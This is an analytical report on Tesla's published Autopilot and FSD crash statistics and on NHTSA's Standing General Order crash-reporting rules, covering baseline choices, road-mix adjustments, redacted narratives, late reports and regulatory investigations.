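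*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compares the versions using archived web pages. The revision lowered Autopilot's crash rate by an average of 3.6% but changed the non-Autopilot figures far more. In the earlier version, Teslas driven without Autopilot through early 2021 averaged 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 69.7 without them. The revised version combined these two groups and gave an average of 71.3, higher than either. For the same quarters, the revision raised Autopilot's apparent advantage over other Teslas from about 1.8 times to 2.6 times, though Autopilot's own rate hardly changed.

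Nearly all Teslas drive with some active safety feature on, so the combined average should be close to the average for that group. Automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which studies insurance data, found that owners of various makes left 93% of such systems on even when the car remembered the setting between drives. Tesla's features can't all run at once, because one works only below 10 mph and another only above 40. This rules out one possibility Goodall considered, that Tesla counted a car as having active safety only when every feature was running. Tesla may have classified the cars in some other way, or data may be missing.

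The 2025 figures contain the same puzzle. For the third quarter, the Vehicle Safety Report gave one crash per 993,000 miles driven without Autopilot. The dashboard's counts for manually driven Teslas in North America, including old cars without active safety features, work out to one major collision per 2.05 million miles in the same quarter. The two publications may define or select crashes differently. But if the dashboard figure is the right baseline, Autopilot's advantage that quarter was about threefold instead of more than sixfold, before any adjustment for roads.

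### Taking the FSD headline apart

In Tesla's November 2025 figures, Teslas using FSD went 8.9 million highway miles between major collisions, 5.9 times the US average of 1.5 million. That was only 1.8 times the distance for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, which went about 5 million miles.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineering professor who specializes in autonomous vehicle safety, made this recalculation in *New Tesla FSD safety data* and argued that it is the right starting point for anyone asking whether to turn FSD on. The dashboard supports the figure, listing 142 major collisions in 1.21 billion highway miles on FSD and 2,430 in 11.41 billion manual miles, which makes FSD's rate 45% lower. The manual rate is 1.5 to 2.2 times FSD's at the 95% interval.

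The eightfold claim of February 2026 can be broken into three steps. Old Teslas without active safety features went 855,000 miles per major collision, 1.3 times the US average. Teslas driven manually with those features went 2.2 million, a further 2.6 times. FSD's 5.3 million is 2.4 times better again. Only the last step concerns FSD, and part of it comes from easier roads. These are the dashboard's figures for 2025, covering FSD on Hardware 4, the computer in Tesla's newer cars:

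| Type of road | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Same, manual with active safety | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 63% | 46% |
| Arterials (major through roads) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collectors (busy town streets) | 0.383 | 0.760 | 22% | 33% |
| Local access roads | 0.597 | 0.999 | 4% | 11% |
| All roads | 0.200 | 0.507 | 100% | 100% |

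With all roads combined, FSD's major collision rate looks 2.5 times better than that of manually driven cars. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as those cars, with its own collision rate on each type, it would have had 0.262 major collisions per million miles, and its advantage would drop to 1.9 times. With 382 FSD crashes in the count, chance could move that figure to roughly 1.7 or 2.2, but could not plausibly account for the whole advantage.

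Changes in the road mix also distort trends. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026. At the 2025 rates, that shift would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7% even if the software did not change.

On comparable roads, the dashboard shows some progress. Off highways, FSD's major collision rate fell by about 41% between 2024 and 2025, from 77 crashes in 134 million miles to 240 in 706 million, a difference too large to be due to chance. Tesla reports an improvement on all three classes of non-highway road, though only the fall on urban collectors is statistically significant by itself. The overall fall came after the release of v13, when the results in the volunteers' logs also improved. On highways the rate rose by 17%, but the 2024 rate was based on only 29 crashes, so there may have been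 no real change.

### What the remaining advantage could contain

Most of the remaining problems bias the statistics in FSD's favor. Some affect only the comparison with the US average, while others also affect the comparison with manually driven Teslas.

**Airbags and tow trucks.** This error affects only the US average and is the largest anyone has measured. For Reuters (2026), Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, recalculated Tesla's earlier claim of a tenfold advantage. He used federal data on crashes in which airbags deployed for the other vehicles, and found that Teslas on Autopilot or FSD went about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle.

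Tesla kept the towed-vehicle baseline for its FSD figures. Dividing the February 2026 ratios by three is a rough correction, because Benedetti worked with an earlier claim. After this correction, FSD is about 2.7 times better than the average vehicle, and manually driven Teslas with active safety features are only about 1.1 times better. The old Teslas would crash more than twice as often as the average vehicle, so they are a poor stand-in for the national fleet, although Tesla uses them as one.

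Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all US vehicles, according to Reuters. Newer cars of every make have features such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, so the age difference favors Tesla in comparisons with the US average. Nobody has published an adjustment for it. Comparing Teslas only with other Teslas removes most of the problem. Some remains in the dashboard because its FSD figures cover only cars with the newer hardware, while its figures for manually driven cars have no such limit.

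Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for weather, time of day, traffic density or the complexity of the situation. All four could favor FSD if drivers turn it off when conditions are hard, and the public figures don't show by how much. If drivers never used FSD in conditions four times as dangerous as the rest, and those conditions made up 30% of manual miles on each type of road, the manual crash rate would be 1.9 times FSD's even if FSD made no difference. Selection that extreme seems unlikely, but a milder version is very likely, so the true benefit is probably smaller than the 1.9-fold difference in the public figures.

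Drivers who use FSD may differ from other Tesla drivers. Koopman divides the 6.4 billion miles then driven on FSD by the roughly 2.9 million US cars equipped with it and gets about 2,200 miles per car, so many owners must use it rarely or never. Those who pay for it may be older, live in wealthier areas or drive on better roads. Koopman expects these differences to favor FSD, which is plausible but unmeasured. Goodall's 11% roughly indicates the size of one of these differences, though it compares Tesla owners with the public rather than FSD users with other Tesla owners.

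Tesla counts a crash as an FSD crash if the system was active within five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's General Order uses a 30-second window. At 65 mph, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30. Tesla's shorter window can only lower FSD's count, because Tesla classes a crash as manual if FSD was last active between five and 30 seconds before impact.

Tesla hasn't published a crash count using a 30-second window. Manual crashes outnumber FSD crashes by 33 to 1, so reclassifying some manual crashes as FSD crashes would raise FSD's rate but barely change the manual rate. FSD's count would have to nearly double to cancel its 1.9-fold advantage. A short window could miss some of FSD's crashes, but it seems unlikely to miss that many.

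The worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data, and NHTSA has also found gaps in Tesla's telemetry. Missing data lowers the crash count for all Teslas, which makes them look safer relative to the US average. Its effect on comparisons between Teslas is uncertain. Benedetti's correction implies roughly 50 airbag crashes per 100 million miles nationally, compared with about one death, so missing every fatal crash would lower the airbag crash rate by only around 2%. If cars also fail to report less severe crashes, the error could be much larger.

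Tesla publishes no death rate for FSD, which is a serious gap in the evidence for its claim that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. That figure assumes that a Tesla on FSD replaces every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles. Tesla says it doesn't publish a death rate because a car's automatic crash report doesn't record whether anyone died. Koopman replies that Tesla must know of many deaths from lawsuits, and could sample injuries from its own insurance business.

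Tesla's cars have now driven far enough to measure a fatality rate. At the national fatality rate, the 4.4 billion miles in the February 2026 figures would produce about 48 deaths, enough to measure a rate to within about 28%. A comparison with other new cars on similar roads would still be difficult, but Tesla is better placed than anyone else to attempt it.

### Testing Koopman's critique

Koopman argued that the November 2025 page still had so many problems that "we can conclude nothing useful" about FSD's practical safety, and that a fair comparison might even show FSD to be more dangerous. Most of Koopman's objections hold up, but one of the more dramatic ones does not.

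In Tesla's baseline, a major collision occurs every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles elsewhere, so crashes are about three times as common per mile off highways. Koopman contrasts this with NHTSA's finding that death rates are 1.92 times higher on rural roads. Multiplying the two ratios gives a 5.7-fold discrepancy, which Koopman says could swamp any safety advantage for FSD.

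The multiplication compares deaths with crashes, and rural roads with highways. Many rural roads are two-lane roads that Tesla wouldn't class as highways, and many highways run through cities. Higher speeds also make each crash deadlier, so a fast road can have fewer crashes per mile than a city street but more deaths.

Goodall's national data can be used to check this by comparing crash rates on freeways with crash rates elsewhere. There were 386 crashes serious enough to report to the police per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 elsewhere. Minor crashes were more than four times as common off freeways. Airbag deployments were about equally common, at 29 per 100 million miles on freeways and 26 elsewhere, but the study covered only about 35 million miles, so these rates come from roughly nine crashes and give Koopman little support. Tesla's dashboard includes more than 12,000 major collisions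 among manually driven cars with active safety features, and these were 3.5 times as common off highways, so a threefold difference is plausible.

Koopman was right that the November page didn't clearly define "highway". The most dangerous roads are often state highways without controlled access, and in one Pennsylvania data set their death rate was 6.5 times that of the state's turnpike. If manual miles on such roads counted as highway miles, FSD would look safer than it is. The dashboard avoids this problem by defining highways as limited-access roads and reporting arterials separately.

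With that definition and the crash counts, the evidence now supports a stronger conclusion than Koopman could draw from the November page. Teslas with drivers supervising FSD have fewer airbag crashes per mile than manually driven Teslas on the same type of road. The figures don't show how much of the difference comes from FSD and how much from when drivers choose to use it.

### What Reuters found inside and outside Tesla

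Tesla's executives have relied heavily on the comparison with the average driver. Chief financial officer Vaibhav Taneja said in July 2025 that a car on FSD was ten times safer, and the chair of the board repeated this in November at the meeting that approved Musk's pay package of up to $1 trillion. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that Tesla has also presented its self-published figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands.

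For its May 2026 investigation, Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method. Ten said it amounted to misleading marketing. Two researchers besides Benedetti checked the airbag calculation and agreed with it. Benedetti warned that the result doesn't show FSD to be three times safer than the average driver, because the other flaws remain. Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions. NHTSA referred questions about the safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment. A June 2026 letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026) raised the airbag objection with NHTSA.

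Reuters also interviewed nine former Tesla workers who had labeled video for training FSD, and a former self-driving engineer. The labelers described cars that failed to brake on freeway exits, drove into construction zones or nearly hit children. Reuters didn't see the videos. Similar accounts from several people are good evidence that these failures happened, but Tesla assigned the workers particular clips to review, so their impressions can't show how often FSD fails.

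The former employees' recollections are relevant to the volunteers' logs in two ways. They recalled that large screens in the Utah office showed miles between driver interventions, a figure Tesla has never published. One said it went up and down "like the stock market," with no consistent improvement. Four said managers often started new projects because of news stories or social media posts about FSD's mistakes. Work on railroad crossings, for example, followed news reports of cars failing to stop at them. Such posts may be unrepresentative, but they seem to have directed Tesla's engineers to specific faults.

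### What insurance records can add

Insurance claims provide an outside check because they don't depend on a car's telemetry or on Tesla's definition of a crash. Koopman reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), HLDI's sister organization, regards systems like FSD as conveniences, not safety features, and that Teslas have lackluster records on injury and medical claims in its loss data. The claims records are consistent with the rough estimate that a manually driven Tesla has airbag crashes about as often as the average vehicle, and they are evidence against any suggestion that Teslas in general are several times safer.

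They are weaker evidence about FSD itself, because an insurer's loss rate covers all of a car's driving, whether or not the system was on, and Goodall notes that police crash records don't identify its use either. In the dashboard's data, FSD on Hardware 4 accounts for only 7% of the miles. Even if it caused the entire difference in crash rates on each type of road, it would have prevented about 370 major collisions out of some 13,600. A reduction of about 3% would be very hard to detect in insurance losses, which also vary with repair costs, the drivers and where they live.

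## The crash reports US regulators require

Tesla decides which crash statistics to publish and what to count as a crash. Manufacturers have less choice under NHTSA's General Order, which since 2021 has required named companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system or an ADS was on. NHTSA can fine companies that fail to report, and it publishes the reports monthly. No other national reporting requirement covers these vehicles. But companies report only the crashes they learn about, and they don't have to say how far their vehicles drove.

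### Who must report, and which crashes

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. As of May 2026, it applied to 106 companies, including carmakers, truck makers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of driving software. Vehicle owners, independent dealers and government bodies do not have to report.

A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended and the outcome was serious enough. The threshold is lower for an ADS because no human is responsible for the driving.

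| Outcome | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Within five days | Within five days |
| Transport to a hospital for treatment | Within five days | Within five days |
| Strike of a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | Within five days | Within five days |
| Towing of any vehicle | No report | Within five days |
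| Other property damage above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Lesser damage, if the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Lesser damage, if another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle | No report | No report |

The General Order's definitions are deliberately broad. If a car brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it collide, the braking car's manufacturer may have to report the crash even though nothing touched that car. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts as use. An airbag deployment counts in any of the vehicles involved, so the order covers crashes that Tesla's definition of a major collision leaves out, such as one in which only the other car's airbags deploy.

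NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, says the 30-second window is meant to allow for the time it takes to pass control between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about which of them is driving. It adds that changing the window would make new reports harder to compare with earlier ones. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most cars sold in the United States, wants a five-second window, in line with a UN regulation used in Europe.

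A window as long as 30 seconds suits a rule meant to bring crashes to an investigator's attention, because the investigator can later discard those that the driver caused alone. It is less suitable for calculating a crash rate. IIHS (2026) has suggested keeping the 30-second window but also recording which level of automation was in use immediately before impact, which would serve both purposes.

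A company's duty to report starts when it has "notice" of a crash, even if it hasn't verified the facts. Notice can come from the car itself, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. One report from September 2026, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, concerns a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas that drove over a pothole at about 29 mph. One of its two riders later alleged that they had sought medical care. The public data lists this as a collision with a fixed object that caused a minor injury with hospitalization.

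NHTSA accepts unverified reports so that it can learn about crashes while the evidence is fresh. As a result, many reports can't be used as evidence against the system. When the agency reviewed 956 crashes for its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, it set aside 489, according to its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It did so because the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or there was too little information to judge.

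### What the 2025 amendment changed

The amendment removed one of the main triggers for reporting Level 2 crashes. CarExpert's *Tesla accounts for most US driver assist crashes but there's a caveat* describes the original criteria, under which a Level 2 crash was reportable if a vehicle had to be towed. Such a crash is now reportable only if it also meets one of the other tests, such as an airbag deployment.

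The old rule covered every ADS vehicle crash, however minor. The amendment dropped minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle. *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), from the body that represents state licensing agencies, objects to this change. It argues that a robotaxi that fails to avoid someone else's mistake may also have a defect, and that a pattern of small failures can be an early sign of a large one.

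AAMVA overstates how many crashes no longer have to be reported. It says the new test requires both damage above $1,000 and an ADS vehicle that was alone or did the striking, but either is enough. The Alliance points out that a small bump can easily cost more than $1,000 when a vehicle has expensive sensors. This creates a different problem, because companies will have to report some bumps for robotaxis with costly sensors on their bumpers that they wouldn't for cheaper vehicles.

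NHTSA replied to AAMVA that, after thousands of reports, it has found fender benders less useful than serious crashes for deciding what to investigate. Prioritizing serious crashes is a reasonable use of limited staff, but a fault that first shows up in trivial collisions will take longer to find.

Other changes affect the number of records but not which crashes must be reported. Before June 2025, a carmaker and its software supplier both had to report the same crash. Now one report is normally enough, unless the two companies have different information. Companies no longer have to file when they have nothing to report, or update a report when nothing has changed. NHTSA estimates that the changes have cut annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

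As a result, anyone who combines the old and new counts into one series will see changes that never happened on the road. Suppose a Level 2 system had 100 reportable crashes a month under the old rule, and 25 of them qualified only because a vehicle was towed. If driving then grew by 20% and the crash rate stayed the same, the new rule would produce 90 reports a month. The series would show a 10% fall in crashes even though crashes had risen by 20%.

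NHTSA publishes the two sets of data in separate files. It used to sort crashes in its charts by the system a vehicle was equipped with, and now sorts them by the system that was on. Some companies had labeled Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2, and the agency has been working with them to correct this.

Researchers can partly work around the break by using only outcomes that both versions cover, such as airbag deployments, and by removing duplicates. NHTSA supplies an identifier that links reports of the same crash, but it can be missing or wrong. IIHS has asked NHTSA to keep its identifiers consistent between releases and to provide one up-to-date record per crash.

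IIHS tried to use the data in a study comparing driverless vehicles with human drivers. It excluded 25% of the unique records because the event wasn't on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remaining crashes because they were less severe than those people typically report to the police, which left about one record in six. The total number of ADS reports is therefore a very poor guide to how many crashes of the police-reported kind these vehicles have.

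### Why the first release was not a ranking

NHTSA published the first ten months of Level 2 data in June 2022. Of 392 crashes, 273 involved Teslas and 90 involved Hondas, according to The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems*. The headline is true only of the number of reported crashes. Ranking the systems would also require knowing how much each company's system was used and how likely its crashes were to be reported.

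Nobody published how many miles cars drove with such systems on. Tesla had roughly 830,000 cars equipped with them on US roads, far more than most other carmakers, according to South China Morning Post's *US likely to single out Tesla for crashes involving Autopilot*. But fleet size is a weak substitute for those mileage figures.

Manufacturers learned of 258 of the 392 crashes through data sent by the car and 139 through complaints or claims, with a few known from more than one source. Without telemetry, they might have known about little more than a third of the crashes. Tesla's cars report crashes automatically, while other manufacturers sometimes waited months to hear about one.

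Differences in reporting could account for the whole gap between Tesla's and Honda's crash counts. Suppose that Tesla learned of 90% of its reportable crashes and Honda of 30%, as with the invented Systems A and B. The true totals would then be about 303 for Tesla and 300 for Honda. The real probabilities are unknown, so the published counts can't show whether one system was safer than the other.

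The data also didn't include crashes that the systems had prevented. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, made this point in the Los Angeles Times' *Most driver-assist crashes involved Teslas, new data show* (2022), and argued that firm conclusions would require examining closely the roles of the system, the driver and the road in each crash. A good rate comparison, unlike a list of crashes, would capture prevented crashes indirectly, because a system that prevents them has fewer crashes per mile.

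Tesla's share of all Level 2 reports has since grown from 70% to about 85%. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) puts Tesla's total at nearly 4,000 crashes and calls the repeated monthly records worrying, though he accepts that Tesla probably has the most miles. Records are probably to be expected, since Tesla reports that its customers drove about 0.24 billion miles a month on FSD between the summers of 2024 and 2025, and more than 0.9 billion a month between February and August 2026. With nearly four times as much driving, crashes could rise steeply even if the crash rate fell. The public can't tell whether the rate rose or fell, because the crash reports also cover Autopilot, whose mileage is missing from those mileage figures.

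### Crashes that manufacturers never hear about

Many Level 2 cars can't record whether the driver-assistance system was on, or can't send that information to the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then learn of a crash only from the owner. If the owner never mentions the system, the crash stays out of the data. After filing a report, a company must pass on any new information it receives, but it doesn't have to look for more.

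Two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, show that whether a company learns of a crash can depend on chance. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when federal crash investigators contacted the company. The product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports (2026) cites the investigators' finding that Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had never designed the data collection program to transmit crash data.

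Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to close this gap by requiring any manufacturer that is technically able to monitor its cars to identify and report their crashes. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers information from any source and in any form. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that chooses not to collect crash signals has nothing to report. The present rule therefore gives manufacturers a reason not to collect them.

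In the fuller report on its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA concluded that Tesla was not aware of every crash involving Autopilot, including some severe ones. A Tesla needs a cellular connection and an undamaged antenna to send crash data. Tesla also received data mostly for crashes in which an airbag or another explosive restraint had fired, and airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021.

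Most crashes in which no airbag deploys are too minor to be reportable for a Level 2 system, so this doesn't mean Tesla fails to report 82% of the crashes it should. The gap matters most for reportable crashes that seldom set off an airbag. A car that hits a pedestrian or a cyclist may not slow enough to deploy one. The Alliance says airbag deployment is now the most common reason for a report, which may partly reflect what cars are built to detect. Tesla's FSD statistics now include minor collisions in which no restraint deployed, so its telemetry has probably improved since the review.

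Only 12 of the 467 crashes that NHTSA kept in its Autopilot analysis appeared in owner complaints. General Order or media reports included 421, and information from Tesla included 259, with many crashes in both. These figures suggest that NHTSA would have had far fewer cases to study without compulsory reports. They don't measure what share of all crashes the General Order captures, because the analysis could include only crashes the agency had learned about.

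### The argument over mileage

NHTSA declined to add mileage to the General Order's reporting requirements in 2026, when it asked the public to comment on extending them. In the May notice, it called the General Order "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and said it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons of different technologies. The agency argued that requiring total mileage would change the program's focus and add to its burden. Investigators who need a company's mileage can demand it during a follow-up.

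The critics want different things, and not all of them asked for mileage.

| | Main complaint about the data | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS | Researchers can't readily compare the crashes with those of human drivers | Monthly mileage by location, one record per crash, and severity codes that match police data |
| Consumer Reports | Companies can hide the narrative or avoid receiving notice | A strong presumption of openness, and a duty to use available vehicle data |
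| Alliance for Automotive Innovation | Counts without mileage or fleet size are of limited use, and reporting costs more than NHTSA thinks | No Level 2 reports, a five-second window and fewer minor crashes |
| Senators Markey and Blumenthal | NHTSA can't check companies' safety claims | Mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, the data behind safety claims, and reports of some events without a crash |

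The Alliance, which represents carmakers, criticizes the data for lacking mileage but doesn't propose that its members supply it, though they are in the best position to do so. Instead, it proposes ending Level 2 reporting altogether, arguing that the driver remains in control and that NHTSA has other sources, including owner complaints. The Autopilot analysis is strong evidence against relying on complaints. NHTSA rejected the proposal, saying that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations.

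The Alliance has a better case on the reporting burden. NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year and estimates two hours for each. But a manufacturer must also examine crashes that turn out not to be reportable. Under a separate early-warning rule, companies submitted an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. Not all of these involved cars with driver assistance, but the share involving such cars is growing. By the 2025 model year, roughly half of new vehicles were available with a system that steers and controls speed while the driver's hands stay on the wheel.

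Reporting mileage would probably add little to that burden for companies that already record it. If each of the 110 companies NHTSA expects to be covered filed a mileage report every month, and each report took as long as a crash report, the total would rise by 2,640 hours a year, or about 14%. A breakdown by location might take longer. Robotaxi operators already track every vehicle they run, but a carmaker with limited telemetry may not know how many miles its customers drive with the system on. The burden is therefore a weak reason to excuse robotaxi operators from reporting mileage, though a stronger one for some makers of Level 2 cars.

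NHTSA's argument from purpose is stronger, since a single well-documented crash can reveal a defect whatever the mileage. But mileage would also help with early warning. If reports about one system double in six months, whether the agency should investigate may depend on whether driving also doubled. Its power to ask for mileage later doesn't help with that first decision, and does little for the public, who may never see what a company hands over during an investigation.

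NHTSA also refused some commenters' request that each report be independently verified. There is good reason for this refusal, because verification would delay the early warning. Reporting mileage wouldn't delay it, because companies could file mileage separately at the end of the month.

In the June 2026 letter released by Senator Markey's office, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal argue that companies promote their systems with safety statistics that the federal regulator lacks the data to check, and that NHTSA's description of the program confirms this. The senators also want reports of sudden stops, traffic violations and obstruction of emergency vehicles. NHTSA had already rejected a narrower proposal to report near misses because of the added burden. Near misses would also be hard to define consistently, but a robotaxi blocking an ambulance is clear enough to report.

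Adding mileage data alone could make some comparisons worse. Dividing Level 2 crash reports by miles driven would favor companies that hear about few of their crashes, as with the invented Systems A and B, and might discourage others from improving their telemetry. Companies should therefore be required to detect Level 2 crashes, as Consumer Reports proposes, before these systems are ranked by crashes per mile. Robotaxi operators usually know when one of their vehicles has crashed, so the missing mileage data is the bigger obstacle to comparing them.

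### Whether compulsion secures accuracy

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, but the possibility of a penalty has not always ensured compliance.

The most serious known failure involved Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging.

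In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty under a consent order with NHTSA. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The civil penalty was only about 1% of the maximum, though the loss of its California permits cost the company far more.

Cruise's omission would not have changed the crash count, because the report still correctly recorded one crash with one injured pedestrian. But the omission concealed the robotaxi's most dangerous behavior, which was to start moving again with a person underneath. Investigators need an honest narrative or the video to find a fault of this kind, because a spreadsheet of dates, places and injuries can't reveal it.

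Tesla is known to have submitted crash reports late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit after finding numerous reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. For most of these crashes, the rules then in force required a report within one or five days of the company learning of the crash. *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (NHTSA, 2025) lists more than 120 reports, some of which arrived in a single batch. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA followed up in October with a formal request, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

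Late reports distort trends even if every crash is eventually reported. The most recent months look safer than they were, and a batch of old reports can later look like a sudden rise if crashes are counted by filing date. Counting by the month of the crash avoids the false rise, but the counts for the most recent months are still incomplete.

NHTSA could spot the delays by comparing crash dates with report dates. This comparison can't reveal crashes that were never reported, so one aim of the audit was to establish whether Tesla still had crashes to report. The agency also checks the data against police reports, news stories and complaints, but this works best for crashes that somebody else has connected with the system. If a police officer records an ordinary collision and the owner doesn't mention driver assistance, there may be no outside record connecting the crash with the system.

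### What Tesla still redacts

Companies can ask NHTSA to treat three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation feature, whether the vehicle was within the conditions for which its system was designed, and the narrative. Investigators still see everything, but the public version leaves out the text the company has marked. NHTSA tells companies to keep confidentiality claims narrow.

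Tesla has nonetheless redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports every year, according to Lambert, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. The missing version information matters just as much, because without it the public can't tell whether a crash involved FSD or the older Autopilot, or use the federal data to check the number of crashes Tesla reports for FSD.

Tesla was the only ADS operator to redact its crash narratives completely until May 2026, when it released all 17 for its robotaxis, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* describes. Most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault. At least two happened while a remote human operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In one, the operator drove the car up a curb and into a metal fence. Without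 the narrative, readers would naturally have blamed the software.

So in this case secrecy had hidden information partly favorable to Tesla's software. The release also weakens any argument that crash narratives are inherently trade secrets. The Dallas pothole report shows that Tesla was still leaving robotaxi narratives readable in September.

Tesla has not done the same for its customers' cars. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the explanation in both crash reports. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported another redacted case, in which a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man.

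Electrek has been identifying such crashes by matching the fields that remain public with local news stories. It converts the time in the report to local time, compares it with the time police gave, and checks the city, the vehicle and whether anyone died. The method can show that a driver assistance system was on in a crash that the press treated as an ordinary accident. But it can't recover Tesla's account of what the car did, and it works best for fatal crashes, because minor ones seldom make the news.

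IIHS wants NHTSA to forbid companies from redacting whole narratives. Consumer Reports would let companies protect real trade secrets, but rarely the details of a crash on a public road. The senators asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact everything. In its May notice, the agency said that federal law prevents it from releasing properly claimed confidential information, and that it would keep reviewing what it could release. But under NHTSA's own rules, a company's request doesn't guarantee confidentiality, and the agency's chief counsel can reject a claim. NHTSA therefore has more discretion than it suggested, at least when a company has marked an entire narrative as confidential instead of specific secrets.

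### The plan for a permanent rule

The current General Order lasts three years from April 24, 2025, and NHTSA can amend it without the public consultation that a federal regulation normally requires. The agency plans to replace it with a regulation. In its alert *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, the law firm Honigman said to expect a proposal in November 2025. By late May 2026 the agency had not published one, and its notice described the rule as planned.

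The collection of reports also needs approval from the White House budget office under a law that limits federal paperwork. The previous approval, granted in March 2023, was for three years, and the May notice asked for three more. NHTSA did not change the General Order in response to the comments. It said most of the proposals went beyond a renewal, and that a proposed regulation might give the public another chance to raise them.

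The Alliance argues that a system covering most new cars should go through formal rulemaking, and IIHS wants public comment before any major change. NHTSA has said it will reconsider the 30-second window as it drafts the regulation, but has made no similar commitment on mileage.

Mileage could also come up in a separate rulemaking on how to assess the safety of ADS vehicles. According to the Office of Management and Budget's list of federal rules, NHTSA will first seek public comment and will identify metrics to predict and track safety outcomes. Tracking crashes over time would require some measure of how much the vehicles drive. However, the rulemaking covers only ADS vehicles, so it would not require mileage data for Level 2 systems such as FSD.

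## What prompted regulators to investigate

NHTSA defends the General Order as an early-warning mechanism, so one test of it is whether its reports lead to investigations. Some recent investigations started with those reports, but in others the first evidence came from owners or the press, because the vehicles had broken traffic laws without hitting anything.

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation. It can upgrade this to an engineering analysis, a more technical stage that typically comes before a recall.

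| Subject | Opened | Evidence at opening | Crashes at opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 4 General Order reports | 4 |
| FSD and traffic laws | October 2025 | 44 owner complaints, 11 General Order reports, 3 media reports | 14 |
| Waymo and school buses | October 2025 | 1 media report | 0 |
| Waymo striking a child | January 2026 | 1 crash reported by Waymo | 1 |

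In the last case, the General Order worked as intended. On January 23, 2026, a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a driverless Waymo struck the child, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency that day and filed its mandatory report five days later. The agency opened an investigation before the end of the month, based on this crash alone.

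### Red lights and wrong lanes

The investigation of FSD and traffic laws, PE25012, relied mainly on owners. It covers about 2.9 million Teslas. These are the figures from the opening file, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025):

| | Owner complaints | General Order and media reports | Share from complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 44 | 14 | 76% |
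| Crashes | 3 | 11 | 21% |
| Incidents with injuries | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| People injured | 5 | 18 | 22% |

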